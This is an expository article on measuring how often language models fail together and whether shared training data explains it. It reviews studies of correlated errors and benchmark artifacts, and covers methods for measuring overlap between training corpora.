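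Most of the overlap came from one misunderstanding. Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, flat triangle, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter. This mistake appeared in programs from several agents and in all three languages. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages whose failures could be compared, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

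The shared fault also affects the statistics. Ron and colleagues report that the 429 joint failures lie 29 standard deviations above the expected number, but their calculation treats each input as separate evidence. If one geometric error produced most of the failures, the experiment recorded a few shared mistakes many times. The dependence is real in these programs, but they tested only one specification, and the ratio could be quite different for another.

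Whether the error came from training data is a separate question. Code that uses the wrong circle may be common on the web, or the wrong circle may be the first idea that occurs to anyone who reads the specification. Students in 1986, before the web existed, also had trouble with the geometry.

Ron and colleagues also tried majority voting with every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have averaged less than one. Voting still removed two thirds of the failures and limited the worst group to 419 per million.

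*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered far more tasks, with far fewer inputs for each. Twelve models attempted 224 programming contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt, making five attempts at each combination. The researchers discarded the 41% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases for each problem, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

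Their measure takes the number of tests that each program fails as given. When programs i and j fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests, independent failures would overlap on FᵢFⱼ/T tests on average. The measure is how many standard deviations the actual overlap is from that average. For example, if two programs each fail three of ten tests, the expected overlap is 0.9 tests. If they fail the same three, the difference is three standard deviations. A weak program therefore doesn't count as dependent just because it fails often.

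On ordinary tests, pairs shared more failures than independence predicts by an average of 2.04 standard deviations, and the excess was significant for 66% of pairs. On edge cases the average rose to 3.39. Failures overlapped less between different models than between repeated attempts by one model, and changing the prompt had almost no effect on the overlap. The least dependent pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, averaged 0.80 standard deviations.

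The formula assumes that all tests in a group are equally hard, so some of this overlap comes from differences in difficulty, the Eckhardt and Lee effect. Separating the edge cases helps, but ten ordinary tests can still differ a good deal in difficulty. Nogueira and colleagues also removed problems that most solutions passed or that most failed, so their figures describe problems of medium difficulty.

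In the voting test, a single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five did so 91% of the time. This gain was 44% of what would be expected if the programs failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Manual inspection found that programs with different patterns of failure often contained the same underlying fault. Counting shared failed tests can therefore miss a shared cause as well as exaggerate one.

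### Groups of more than two models

Pairwise measures cannot determine how often a larger group of models will fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives an example of three models that are each wrong on half the questions. Every pair is wrong together on a quarter of the questions, the rate expected if their errors were independent. Two quite different situations fit these figures.

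| Share of questions | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| No model is wrong | 25% | 0% |
| Exactly one is wrong | 0% | 75% |
| Exactly two are wrong | 75% | 0% |
| All three are wrong | 0% | 25% |

The error correlation is zero for every pair in both situations, yet the group's co-failure rate is 0% in one and 25% in the other. If all three models failed independently, it would be 12.5%. The group's rate matters because a system that chooses among the models' answers, by voting or any other rule, is wrong whenever all of them are.

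Chen, writing for the company KAIKAKU, measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. The main result comes from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on 17 of the 330 questions that all 67 answered, a co-failure rate of 5.2%. No method of choosing among their answers could therefore have been right more than 94.8% of the time. The best single model was right 83.6% of the time.

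Chen compared the 5.2% rate with the prediction of a single-factor model to judge whether it was high. This statistical model gives each question a hidden difficulty, drawn from a bell curve, that affects every language model, and adds separate random variation for each language model. A language model answers wrongly if its combined score falls below its threshold. A single number sets how much of the score is common to all language models, and Chen estimated it from how often pairs were wrong together. The fitted model predicts that all 67 language models will be wrong on 2.1% of questions, or about 7 of the 330. The observed rate is 2.5 times as high. Giving each pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

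The result rests on only 17 questions out of 330 that every model got wrong, and the 95% confidence interval for the co-failure rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Every model failed on 13 of 298 questions in a harder mathematics set, and on 5 of 63 in a set of difficult programming problems, where only 18 models took part. The observed rate was above the prediction in all three sets, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but Chen acknowledges that the size of the gap is uncertain. The observed rate was 2.5 times the prediction on the first set and 8.3 times on the harder mathematics set. Most of that increase came from a lower fitted correlation rather than more shared failures, which were slightly less frequent on the harder set.

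The single-factor model is close to Eckhardt and Lee's, with a particular distribution of difficulty. The difference means that there were more questions that every model got wrong than a bell curve predicts. Gaps in shared training data could cause this, but so could problems too hard for any current model, or a wrong answer key. Ten faulty keys among the 330 would account for the difference between 17 and 7. In the programming test, Chen guarded against faulty keys by keeping only problems whose published solution passed the grader.

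The calculation is also easy to get wrong. An earlier version used the ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong results (0.53) as the correlation between the hidden scores. Reducing a continuous score to right or wrong weakens the correlation. The tetrachoric correlation corrects for this, and it was 0.78. With the uncorrected number, the observed rate appeared to be 32 times the predicted rate instead of 2.5 times.

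Chen also found that the form of a question can determine whether a group fails together. When 79 graduate-level science questions came with multiple-choice options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without the options, all 18 models tested were wrong on 10 of them. Options give every model a chance of guessing correctly, and in a large group at least one usually will. A panel of five models graded the answers given without options, and the count of 10 depended on how many graders had to approve an answer. It would have been 3 if one approval were enough and 19 if all five were required.

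### Patterns that come from the test

Multiple-choice tests can also make two models fail together when what one knows is unrelated to what the other knows. Suppose each question has four options, equally likely to be correct. Each model knows the answers to an independently chosen random half of the questions and answers "A" to the rest. Each then fails on 37.5% of questions, and both fail on 18.75%, compared with 14.1% if their failures were independent. Whenever both are wrong, both have answered "A", so their agreement when wrong is 100%.

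Llama-3.2-1B, the model behind the letter pattern that Ali found, has a similar habit and answered "A" in 81% of its replies. Ali gave every model 500 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, four times, moving the options along by one letter each time. The pattern in the new arrangements correlated with the original at 0.60 to 0.64 when questions were matched by correct letter, but only at −0.06 to 0.16 when each question was matched with itself.

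Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four arrangements. Someone who guesses with a fixed preference among the letters has at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing this. Only a marginal pattern remained, and it disappeared when Ali kept just one model from each group of near-identical releases, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Those releases may well fail together because of common training data, but Ali did not test why. The method can also miss real patterns. In simulations, it usually failed to detect a second skill that was half as strong as overall skill and affected 125 science and mathematics questions.

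Using the same random seed for a whole pass makes a model's answers correlated, because the same random numbers help to choose each one. A draw that favours "B" on one question then favours it on many others, so a benchmark of 500 questions provides less evidence than 500 independent answers would. When Ali used the same worked examples for a whole pass, one model copied the answer letters from them.

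### A checklist for a sound measurement

1. Draw the inputs from the work that the models will do. Removing very easy or very hard inputs changes the co-failure rate, so report any filtering.
2. Define failure before testing, and save each model's full answer as well as its mark. Otherwise nobody can check later whether the models made the same mistake.
3. Ask every question several times, with a new seed for each answer, and compare attempts across models. Include repeated attempts by one model as a reference for how much overlap to expect from near-identical partners.
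4. Rotate the options in multiple-choice tests, and test some questions without options. Count unreadable replies separately. They made up only 1.3% of the replies in Ali's study but affected 217 of the 500 questions.
5. Read every input on which all the models failed, and check the answer key and the grader.
6. Report each model's failure rate, the number of joint failures, the excess and the ratio, with confidence intervals. Even if 300 inputs produce no joint failure, the true rate could be as high as 1%.
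7. Count the failures of the whole group directly if the system uses more than two models.
8. Count distinct faults as well as failed inputs where possible, because one bug can produce hundreds of joint failures.
9. Compare the result with a baseline that allows for input difficulty, and name the models that supplied the difficulty estimates. Identify any that are near-copies of the models under test or that probably learned from the same data.
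10. Publish the result for each input, so that others can apply a different baseline.

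## Comparing existing models to find the source of shared failures

After measuring excess co-failure, an analyst can look for its source without training any models only by comparing existing ones to find which pairs fail together most and what those pairs have in common. These comparisons take little compute because hundreds of models have already been tested on the same public benchmarks, but the results don't directly show what data the models were trained on.

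### Shared wrong answers among hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* makes this comparison on three sets of results. Two come from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, runs one, and Stanford University runs the other, HELM, which also covers commercial models. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

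For the leaderboards, the researchers measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. For the résumés, they measured how strongly the models' deviations from the human ratings were correlated. They then used regression to estimate how agreement varied with each property of a pair, holding the other listed properties fixed.

| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
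| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Items per model | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 0.42 | 0.60 | not applicable |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 0.127 | 0.33 | not applicable |
| Change if both models have the same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Change if both have the same architecture | +0.076 | not included | not included |
| Change if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.136 | +0.086 |
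| Variation between pairs that the regression explains | 34% | 61% | 42% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would by chance. The chance baseline is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, compared with four on HELM. Tempting wrong options account for some of the agreement above chance.

On HELM, models' accuracy predicts how often they make the same mistake far more strongly than whether they come from the same company. When two average models from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the rate is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. This is a problem for operators, who would naturally choose the most accurate models to check each other. The regression's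 tiny standard errors are probably too small, because the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs are not independent. They come from only 349 models, each of which appears in 348 pairs.

The researchers also examined two effects of this overlap. A model judging other models' answers accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, so judges on HELM overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own provider. In a simulated job market, each employer used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably a poor fit, so shared errors don't explain the whole gap.

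On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions. They gave the same answer on 99.87% of those, differing on about four of roughly 3,100. The researchers know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. By comparison, two Llama models from Meta, one apparently built from the other, gave the same answer on only 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

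Shared training data is a poor explanation for agreement this close, because even two training runs on identical data produce different models. More likely, both names refer to versions of one underlying model, or someone recorded the same answers twice. An operator who bought both models for redundancy might have been paying twice for one model.

### Why "same company" cannot stand in for training data

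The study's first sentence lists training data among the kinds of diversity that people expect to help, but none of the regressions in its appendix includes a measure of it. The regressions for the Hugging Face models use company, architecture, number of parameters, generation, accuracy, and whether the model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each input. Those for HELM use company and accuracy. Those for the résumés use company, whether a model is its company's latest, and how closely its ratings match people's.

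Company is a poor substitute for training data. On Hugging Face, "company" means whoever uploaded the model, and many uploaders are individuals who fine-tuned another developer's model, meaning that they trained it a little further on their own data. Dozens of entries are versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Two people who fine-tune the same Qwen model produce models with the same pretraining corpus and nearly the same parameters, yet the regression counts them as coming from different companies. One company can also upload models built on different base models. Abacus.AI, for example, has one entry built on Qwen2 and another built on Llama 3.

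Suppose, for example, that pairs with the same pretraining corpus agree on 70% of shared errors, other pairs agree on 40%, and nothing else has any effect. If 60% of same-company pairs and 30% of different-company pairs share a corpus, then same-company pairs agree 58% of the time and the others 49%. The regression would estimate a 9-point effect for company, although sharing a corpus makes a 30-point difference. In other data, where same-company pairs also have staff and methods in common, the regression could instead overstate the effect of the corpus.

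"Architecture" is also a poor category, because it is the name of the software class that loads the model. The Llama class covers Meta's own models, but also DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and the Falcon3 models from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, whose developers did their own pretraining. It also includes a model with "qwen72b" in its name. Most models in the Qwen2 class, by contrast, descend from Alibaba's releases. The 7.6-point architecture effect therefore combines the effect of similar design with the much stronger effect of a common starting model.

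Analysts rarely have the information they would need to fix the regression by adding training data as a variable. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of how much developers disclose from one release to the next, points out that access to a model's parameters does not ensure access to its training data. Meta named the sources of the first Llama model's training data and gave their proportions, and the regression would need the same kind of information for every model. According to the study, a description of the later instruction-tuning stage cannot replace this information.

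Finding the cause of shared failures in commercial systems was already difficult before chatbots. A Stanford team examined nine commercial systems for text, images and speech on 1.7 million data points, and found that in every setting the systems failed together or succeeded together more often than expected. Lead author Connor Toups explains in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that the team could not pursue the cause because it had no information about the systems' training data or the models inside them.

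### Forecast errors that contain the same outcome

A high correlation can also come from how an analyst defines an error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It concludes that the three act as one oracle with noise, and compares this figure with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. The study suggests three explanations, including overlapping training data, but tests none of them.

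The study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who answer 50% to everything will both have an error of −0.5 when an event happens and +0.5 when it does not. Their errors correlate perfectly, even though they share no information, right or wrong, about the events.

Forecasts that vary at random give almost the same result. If two forecasters' answers are unrelated to each other and to the outcome, the correlation of their errors is

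Var(o) / √[(Var(p₁) + Var(o))(Var(p₂) + Var(o))]

where o is the outcome and p₁ and p₂ are the forecasts. Suppose that half the events happen, so that Var(o) is 0.25, and that each forecaster picks numbers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so that each forecast has a variance of 0.04. The correlation is 0.25/0.29 = 0.86, which is higher than for any pair of models in the study. Forecasters with some skill have a smaller common term, because their forecasts follow the outcome, but the 0.77 does not show that these models resemble each other more than unrelated forecasters would. It does suggest that averaging the three will improve accuracy only a little. That would also be true of forecasters with nothing in common, because averaging cannot remove the uncertainty of the event itself.

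Analysts can fix this by correlating the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not. The outcome is then the same for every event in a group, so it no longer adds to the correlation, and the two random forecasters would score about zero. Doing the same calculation for people who forecast the same questions would give a fairer human comparison than a range from other research.

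The study did guard against the possibility that the models had read about some outcomes during training, since the questions had been settled between 2019 and 2025. It flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right with more than 95% confidence, and found a correlation of 0.78 on the other 414. But the outcome is still part of each model's error on those remaining questions.

The outcome also complicates the study's main evidence that models inherited their biases from human writing. Across five topics, the models' average errors had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT. The match was closest in technology, where both groups' forecasts were too high by 25 points. If fewer technological events happened than anyone could have foreseen, both groups would look biased by a similar amount, even if they had learned from separate sources.

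*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) draws a firmer conclusion from similar evidence. Models from four vendors answered questions about 300 writing systems, and their answers departed from the expected frequencies in nearly the same directions. The paper takes this as evidence of a common training substrate. But correcting every model's answers against the same expected frequencies puts a common term into all four sets of deviations, and the paper reports weaker convergence before this correction. The result could come from the common term, similar training texts, or both.

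Correlating models' predictions directly avoids the problem because predictions don't include the outcome. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many leading models make highly correlated predictions on a forecasting benchmark, and that xAI's Grok 4 is less correlated with the rest and so adds more to a group. An exception like this can help analysts look for the source of shared failures, although Grok 4 could differ in its data, its post-training, or the way it reasons about uncertain events.

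### Replacing one model with another vendor's

Leaderboard comparisons use whichever models are available, but Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, deliberately varied which models worked together. Two agents handled retail and financial tasks in sequence, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction, and ordinary code checked whether each agent had obeyed the rules. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The second ran the same model, a smaller one from the same vendor, or Google's Gemma 3, with 6,000 tasks for each pairing.

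| Second agent | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | Second fails when the first has | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (same model) | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 92% | 6.66 |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 97% | 4.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B (other vendor) | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 87% | 4.67 |

The odds ratio compares the odds that the second agent fails after the first has failed with the odds that it fails after the first has succeeded. It is useful here because it does not change just because one agent fails more or less often. Its logarithm is zero when failures are independent. Replacing the second agent's model clearly lowered the log odds ratio, by about two, but the gain for an operator was smaller than this suggests. With Google's model in the second position, the second agent still failed in 87% of the cases in which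 the first had failed, and excess co-failure fell only from 21.6 to 19.1 percentage points.

Some of this dependence is a cascade, because the second agent received the first one's work. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also tested two arrangements in which the agents worked separately. Substituting a different model reduced dependence there too, but the lowest log odds ratio was still 2.92, an odds ratio of about 18. Changing the vendor as well as the model made no reliable further difference. Each condition used only one model, so this result is weak evidence about vendors in general.

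As a check, one pair of agents in a three-agent arrangement ran Mistral Small throughout, whatever model the third agent used. None of 15 comparisons showed a change in that pair's dependence, so differences between batches of tasks or day-to-day differences in the service are unlikely to explain the main result.

The check cannot show which aspect of the substitution mattered. Gemma 3 and Mistral Small differ in training data, parameters, post-training and design details, and the experiment changed all of these at once. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that the experiment also confounds a model's identity with its capability, and that separating them would require two different models with the same failure rate.

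The remaining dependence may come from the test setup rather than the models. Every agent had to answer within 160 tokens (pieces of text), and the software cut prompts to 3,200 characters, so any model that needed more room would have failed. All the tasks came from six generators. If one or two of them produced most of the failures, that alone would make the models' failures overlap heavily. Counting failures by generator would show whether this happened.

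### Testing the rival explanations

An analyst who attributes shared failures to shared training data has to account for at least seven other explanations. Three of these (a common base model, distillation and common post-training data) are also ways for data to pass between models. They are alternatives to the claim that overlapping web pages caused the failures, but not to the claim that the models' training histories did.

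**Input difficulty.** Hard questions make unrelated models fail together. Tieman and Markou accounted for this by building a separate baseline for each pair of models. They used all the other models in their sample to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would coincide, then combined this with the pair's own error rates. The baseline accounts for hard questions and tempting wrong options, but it also includes any error that every model learned from the web. Shared errors beyond the baseline are therefore evidence of something the pair has in common that the other models lack. To detect an error common to all models, analysts need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from models, such as how often people with relevant training get the question wrong.

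Controlling for a question's average score is a weaker test. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) did this for ten models on 62 questions, and the best models' scores still had an average partial correlation of 0.84. The paper infers that their similarity goes beyond difficulty. But the average includes the weaker models, and questions that are hard for weak models need not be hard for strong ones, so one average per question cannot control for both kinds of difficulty.

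If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on a question, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same true answer. Suppose 3% of the key's answers are wrong, and two models give the true answer to all of those questions. On another 12% of questions, both models are really wrong, and on a third of those they give the same wrong answer by chance. They then give the same answer on (4 + 3)/15, or 47%, of the questions where both are marked wrong. If they improve until both are really wrong on only 3% of questions, agreement rises to (1 + 3)/6, or 67%, although their real mistakes are no more related than before.

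Experts can test whether faulty answer keys explain shared errors by checking the key without seeing the models' answers, then recalculating the results. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports such an audit for 15 small models that estimated quantities. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. The audit flagged 5.5% of the items, and removing them changed the models' common error by only 5.3%, so faulty keys were not the main source. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others, which is some evidence against family-specific data as the cause. The paper does not establish whether the source was similar training text or the items themselves.

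More accurate models may make more similar errors because only the hardest and most misleading questions are left for them to miss. An analyst can test this by comparing a weak pair of models with a strong pair on only the questions that all four missed. If the strong pair still gives the same wrong answer more often, the choice of questions doesn't explain the difference, but similar internal processing might. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (Jiang, Baek and Kolter, 2023) found more shared errors between small image-recognition networks that had learned more of the same features.

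Shared data could still be causing the convergence. Developers of stronger models generally train on more text, and those who want most of the usable web will end up with much the same pages. A regression that holds accuracy fixed could then remove part of the effect of shared data along with the effect of capability.

**Architecture.** The ideal comparison varies the design and keeps the training data the same. The Hugging Face collection may offer such a case, because the Technology Innovation Institute released two Falcon3 models of almost the same size, one with a conventional design and one built on Mamba, which processes text quite differently. If the institute confirmed that both learned from similar data, a large overlap in their errors would show that models can fail together without sharing a design. Comparing the conventional Falcon3 with a Llama model of the same size would then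 show how much overlap a common design produces when the training data differ.

**A common base model.** This is the easiest explanation to check for open models, because their documentation usually names the base and analysts can compare their parameters directly. For closed models, analysts can compare how often two products agree with each other and how often one product agrees with itself when it answers the same questions twice. If the rates are similar, the two products probably have the same base. Analysts should keep only one model from each group with the same base before estimating anything else. Ali included near-identical releases in the comparison of 24 models, and later linked part of the small remaining pattern to two pairs of them.

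In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. The best evidence of this is a shared error that almost no other model makes, because unconnected models can easily make the same common mistake. If model A has made a rare error since its release, and model B makes it only in versions released after A, B may have learned it from A. But both could also have learned it from a third model or from the same obscure page.

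**Common post-training data.** Some developers release a model both before and after instruction tuning. The Hugging Face collection includes such pairs for Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Falcon3. If the untuned versions of two families already make the same mistakes, post-training did not introduce them. If the overlap appears only in the tuned versions, the post-training data or methods are the most likely causes. Untuned models respond badly to direct questions, so both versions should be given the same worked examples and scored on the probabilities they assign to each option. Companies that sell access to closed models rarely offer the untuned version, so outsiders usually cannot run this test on the models that operators use most.

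### Negative and positive controls

A negative control is a case in which the suspected cause cannot operate, so any effect that appears must come from something else. For shared training data, the natural choice is to turn off web search and ask about events that happened after both models finished training, because neither corpus can contain the answer or a false report of it.

The models may still give the same wrong answers. Asked who won last week's mayoral election, both may name the incumbent, a sensible guess that they could have learned from different texts. Shared guessing habits can also come from shared data, so the control tests only whether particular documents taught both models a particular mistake. Suppose that two models give the same wrong answer 60% of the time on older questions and 45% of the time on new ones of similar form and difficulty. Guessing habits could then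 account for 45 points of the agreement, and specific documents might explain the other 15.

As another negative control, analysts could replace the 568 forecasting outcomes with coin flips and recompute the error correlations. No model can have learned anything about a coin flip made afterwards, so a correlation near 0.77 would show that the method itself produces high values.

A positive control is a case where the cause is known to operate, used to check whether the analysis can detect it. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), large corpora contain numerous factual errors, and researchers have shown that models repeat some of them. Analysts can therefore create a positive control by writing false statements about invented places and people, fine-tuning two small models on them, and leaving a third model untouched. Someone who doesn't know which models received the false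 statements would then run the whole analysis.

Varying the number of planted errors shows how sensitive the analysis is. If they affect 1% of 10,000 test questions, and each of two models repeats a planted error 80% of the time, they add about 64 joint failures. That increase should stand out if the pair would otherwise have had 254, give or take about 16 by chance. Planted errors on 0.1% of questions would add only about six joint failures, and a simple count would miss them. Comparing the wrong answers themselves might still reveal them, because few unrelated models would invent the same false name.

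Analysts can also use old hoaxes to look for shared training data, which doesn't require training a model. Wikipedia keeps a list of invented articles that editors failed to notice for years, including one on Jar'Edo Wens, a made-up Australian deity whose page lasted for more than nine years. Two models that repeat such a hoax as fact have probably both learned from that article or from pages that copied it. Well-known hoaxes make poor tests, because later news stories teach models that they are false. Obscure hoaxes that nobody wrote about afterwards are more useful, but analysts have to check that the models aren't just accepting the premise of the question. They can do this by mixing in questions about a name they have just made up. If a model describes that name equally confidently, it is making things up, and its answer about the hoax isn't evidence of what it was trained on.

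## Measuring how much training data two models share

A hoax that two models both repeat is only indirect evidence that they learned from the same pages. An analyst who can obtain both training corpora can directly measure corpus overlap, the amount of material they have in common. The result depends on what counts as the same material and on which total the analyst divides the shared amount by.

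### Dividing by the right total

Jaccard similarity, a common measure of overlap, is the amount of material two corpora share divided by the amount of distinct material in the two combined. Suppose one corpus contains 10 trillion tokens, another contains 1 trillion, and 0.8 trillion tokens of text are in both. The combined total is 10 + 1 − 0.8 = 10.2 trillion tokens, so the similarity is 0.8/10.2, or about 0.08, even though the larger corpus contains 80% of the smaller one. For corpora of these sizes, the similarity can be at most 0.1, which it reaches when the larger contains all of the smaller.

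When one model checks another, the percentage of each corpus that also appears in the other is more useful. Suppose model A trained on the smaller corpus and model B on the larger, and mistakes are spread evenly through the text. If A learned a mistake from a document and B reviews A's work, there is an 80% chance that the document was also in B's corpus. If B learned the mistake and A reviews, the chance is 8%. The reviewer may still have learned the mistake elsewhere, but on this evidence A would be the better reviewer.

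The measured overlap between real corpora also depends on which corpus it is a share of. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik et al., 2026) compared two collections of web pages in seven South Slavic languages, gathered two to three years apart. On average, 18% of the texts in the newer collection were also in the older one, and 27% of the texts in the older collection were also in the newer one. Two developers who use the same websites can therefore end up with mostly different text if they collect it at different times.

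Heavy overlap between pairs of corpora is a poor guide to how much a whole group shares. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) merged seven public Arabic corpora that contained 301 billion tokens after basic filtering. Removing near-duplicates left 178 billion. About 54 billion of those came from at least two of the corpora, but only 30 million came from six.

Alrashed and Orabona also report the share of each corpus's documents that remained after the merger, which ranged from 53% to 98.5%. These figures are a poor measure of how distinctive a corpus is because, when several corpora contained the same document, the program kept the copy it processed first. A corpus processed early would therefore keep documents that it shared with later ones.

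### Deciding when two texts are the same

**Web addresses.** The cheapest method is to count the addresses that appear in both corpora. It misses a news agency story that fifty newspapers published at fifty addresses, and it wrongly counts a page whose text changed between two visits. For their seven pairs of corpora, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the percentage of shared addresses and the percentage of shared texts. They offer a rule of thumb:

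shared texts (%) = 1.35 + 1.22 × shared addresses (%)

The rule for estimating shared text from matching web addresses doesn't transfer very well. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) compared documents from German university websites with public web collections. For German web pages, 6.2% of addresses matched, so the rule predicts 8.9% shared text, but the measured share was 11.3%. For German PDFs, the rule predicts 21.9%, but the measured share was 15.6%. The two teams defined shared text slightly differently, which may explain part of the gap.

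**Exact copies.** A hash function gives identical texts the same short code. Comparing codes finds exact copies quickly, but changing one character in a text changes its code. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, compared ten corpora this way. They found no documents in common between S2ORC, a collection of scientific papers, and peS2o, a cleaned version of S2ORC, because the cleaning had changed the formatting.

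To find near-duplicates, or texts that differ only slightly, programs break each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. They then calculate the Jaccard similarity of two documents, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in both combined. A 100-word document has 96 runs. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 91 of 101 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.90. Changing three well-separated words lowers it to 0.73. Analysts often treat 0.8 as the threshold for a near-duplicate.

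Calculating this for every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so programs use a shortcut called MinHash. The program applies 112 different hash functions to each document's runs and keeps the smallest number that each function produces. For any one function, the probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. The program then divides the 112 numbers into 14 bands of eight and picks out pairs of documents that match on a whole band. If the similarity of two documents is s, the chance that it picks them out is

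1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The shortcut has a 92% chance of picking out a pair with a similarity of 0.8, a 56% chance at 0.7 and a 5% chance at 0.5, so it misses some true near-duplicates and picks out many pairs below the 0.8 threshold. Idahl and colleagues checked samples of their matches, leaving out exact copies, and found that 19% to 67% reached 0.8, depending on the corpora. Some researchers check each match afterwards and others don't, so their published percentages may not be comparable.

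Estimates of shared training data can differ by a factor of more than ten depending on the method and population chosen. One example is Idahl and colleagues' comparison with the German part of FineWeb2, a public collection built from Common Crawl.

| University web pages included | How a match is defined | Share found in FineWeb2 |
|---|---|---|
| All languages | Same text, ignoring punctuation and similar details | 1.1% |
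| All languages | Same address | 2.8% |
| All languages | MinHash match | 5.1% |
| German only | MinHash match | 11.3% |
| German only, with high confidence in the language label | MinHash match | 16.5% |

**Shared word sequences.** MinHash compares whole documents, so it overlooks shared passages. If two 5,000-word pages contain the same 100-word paragraph with a wrong drug dose, their similarity is only about 0.01. Analysts can find the paragraph by searching for long runs of identical words. Short runs match by chance, while long ones miss lightly edited copies. *Data Portraits* (2023) used runs of 50 word pieces. Using the *Koala* index (2023), researchers found that about 5% of questions in PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, contained a string of 25 to 50 words that occurred at least 1,000 times in the pretraining data. These studies established the methods on corpora much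 smaller than those used to train today's leading models.

**Similarity of meaning.** These methods all miss paraphrases and translations. To find them, an analyst can use a model that converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing embeddings takes a lot of computation at this scale, and the threshold for a match is somewhat arbitrary. The comparison can also match passages that contradict each other. "The maximum dose is 5 mg" and "the maximum dose is 50 mg" differ by one number, so their embeddings will usually be close, although only one contains the mistake. Analysts therefore have to read a sample of the matches before treating them as evidence of a shared error.

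### Searching corpora that developers have released

Some tools for open corpora describe what a corpus contains. Elazar and colleagues built What's In My Big Data to count and search terabytes of text. Running their analyses on C4, a web corpus of 154 billion tokens, took about 47 hours and cost roughly $443, which a small research group could afford. They also found that developers reuse one another's collections. Half of the unique documents in RedPajama were also in C4, and half of those in OpenWebText were in The Pile. The Pile includes OpenWebText as a source, so reading the documentation would have revealed the second overlap without any computing.

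The other job is to look for the source of a particular answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the complete training data of the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that is 4.6 trillion tokens. The system finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data and keeps those made of the rarest words. It then retrieves up to ten documents containing each stretch and ranks them by how closely they match the question and answer. The process takes about 4.5 seconds because the system uses an index of positions in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each one.

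To investigate a shared failure, an analyst would need such an index for both models' corpora. The analyst could then search for a wrong answer that both models gave and see whether its wording occurs in each corpus, perhaps on the same page. Liu and colleagues caution that a match doesn't mean the document caused the answer. Word-for-word matching also misses sources that a model has adapted. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables and functions. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how near the top of the results the true source appeared.

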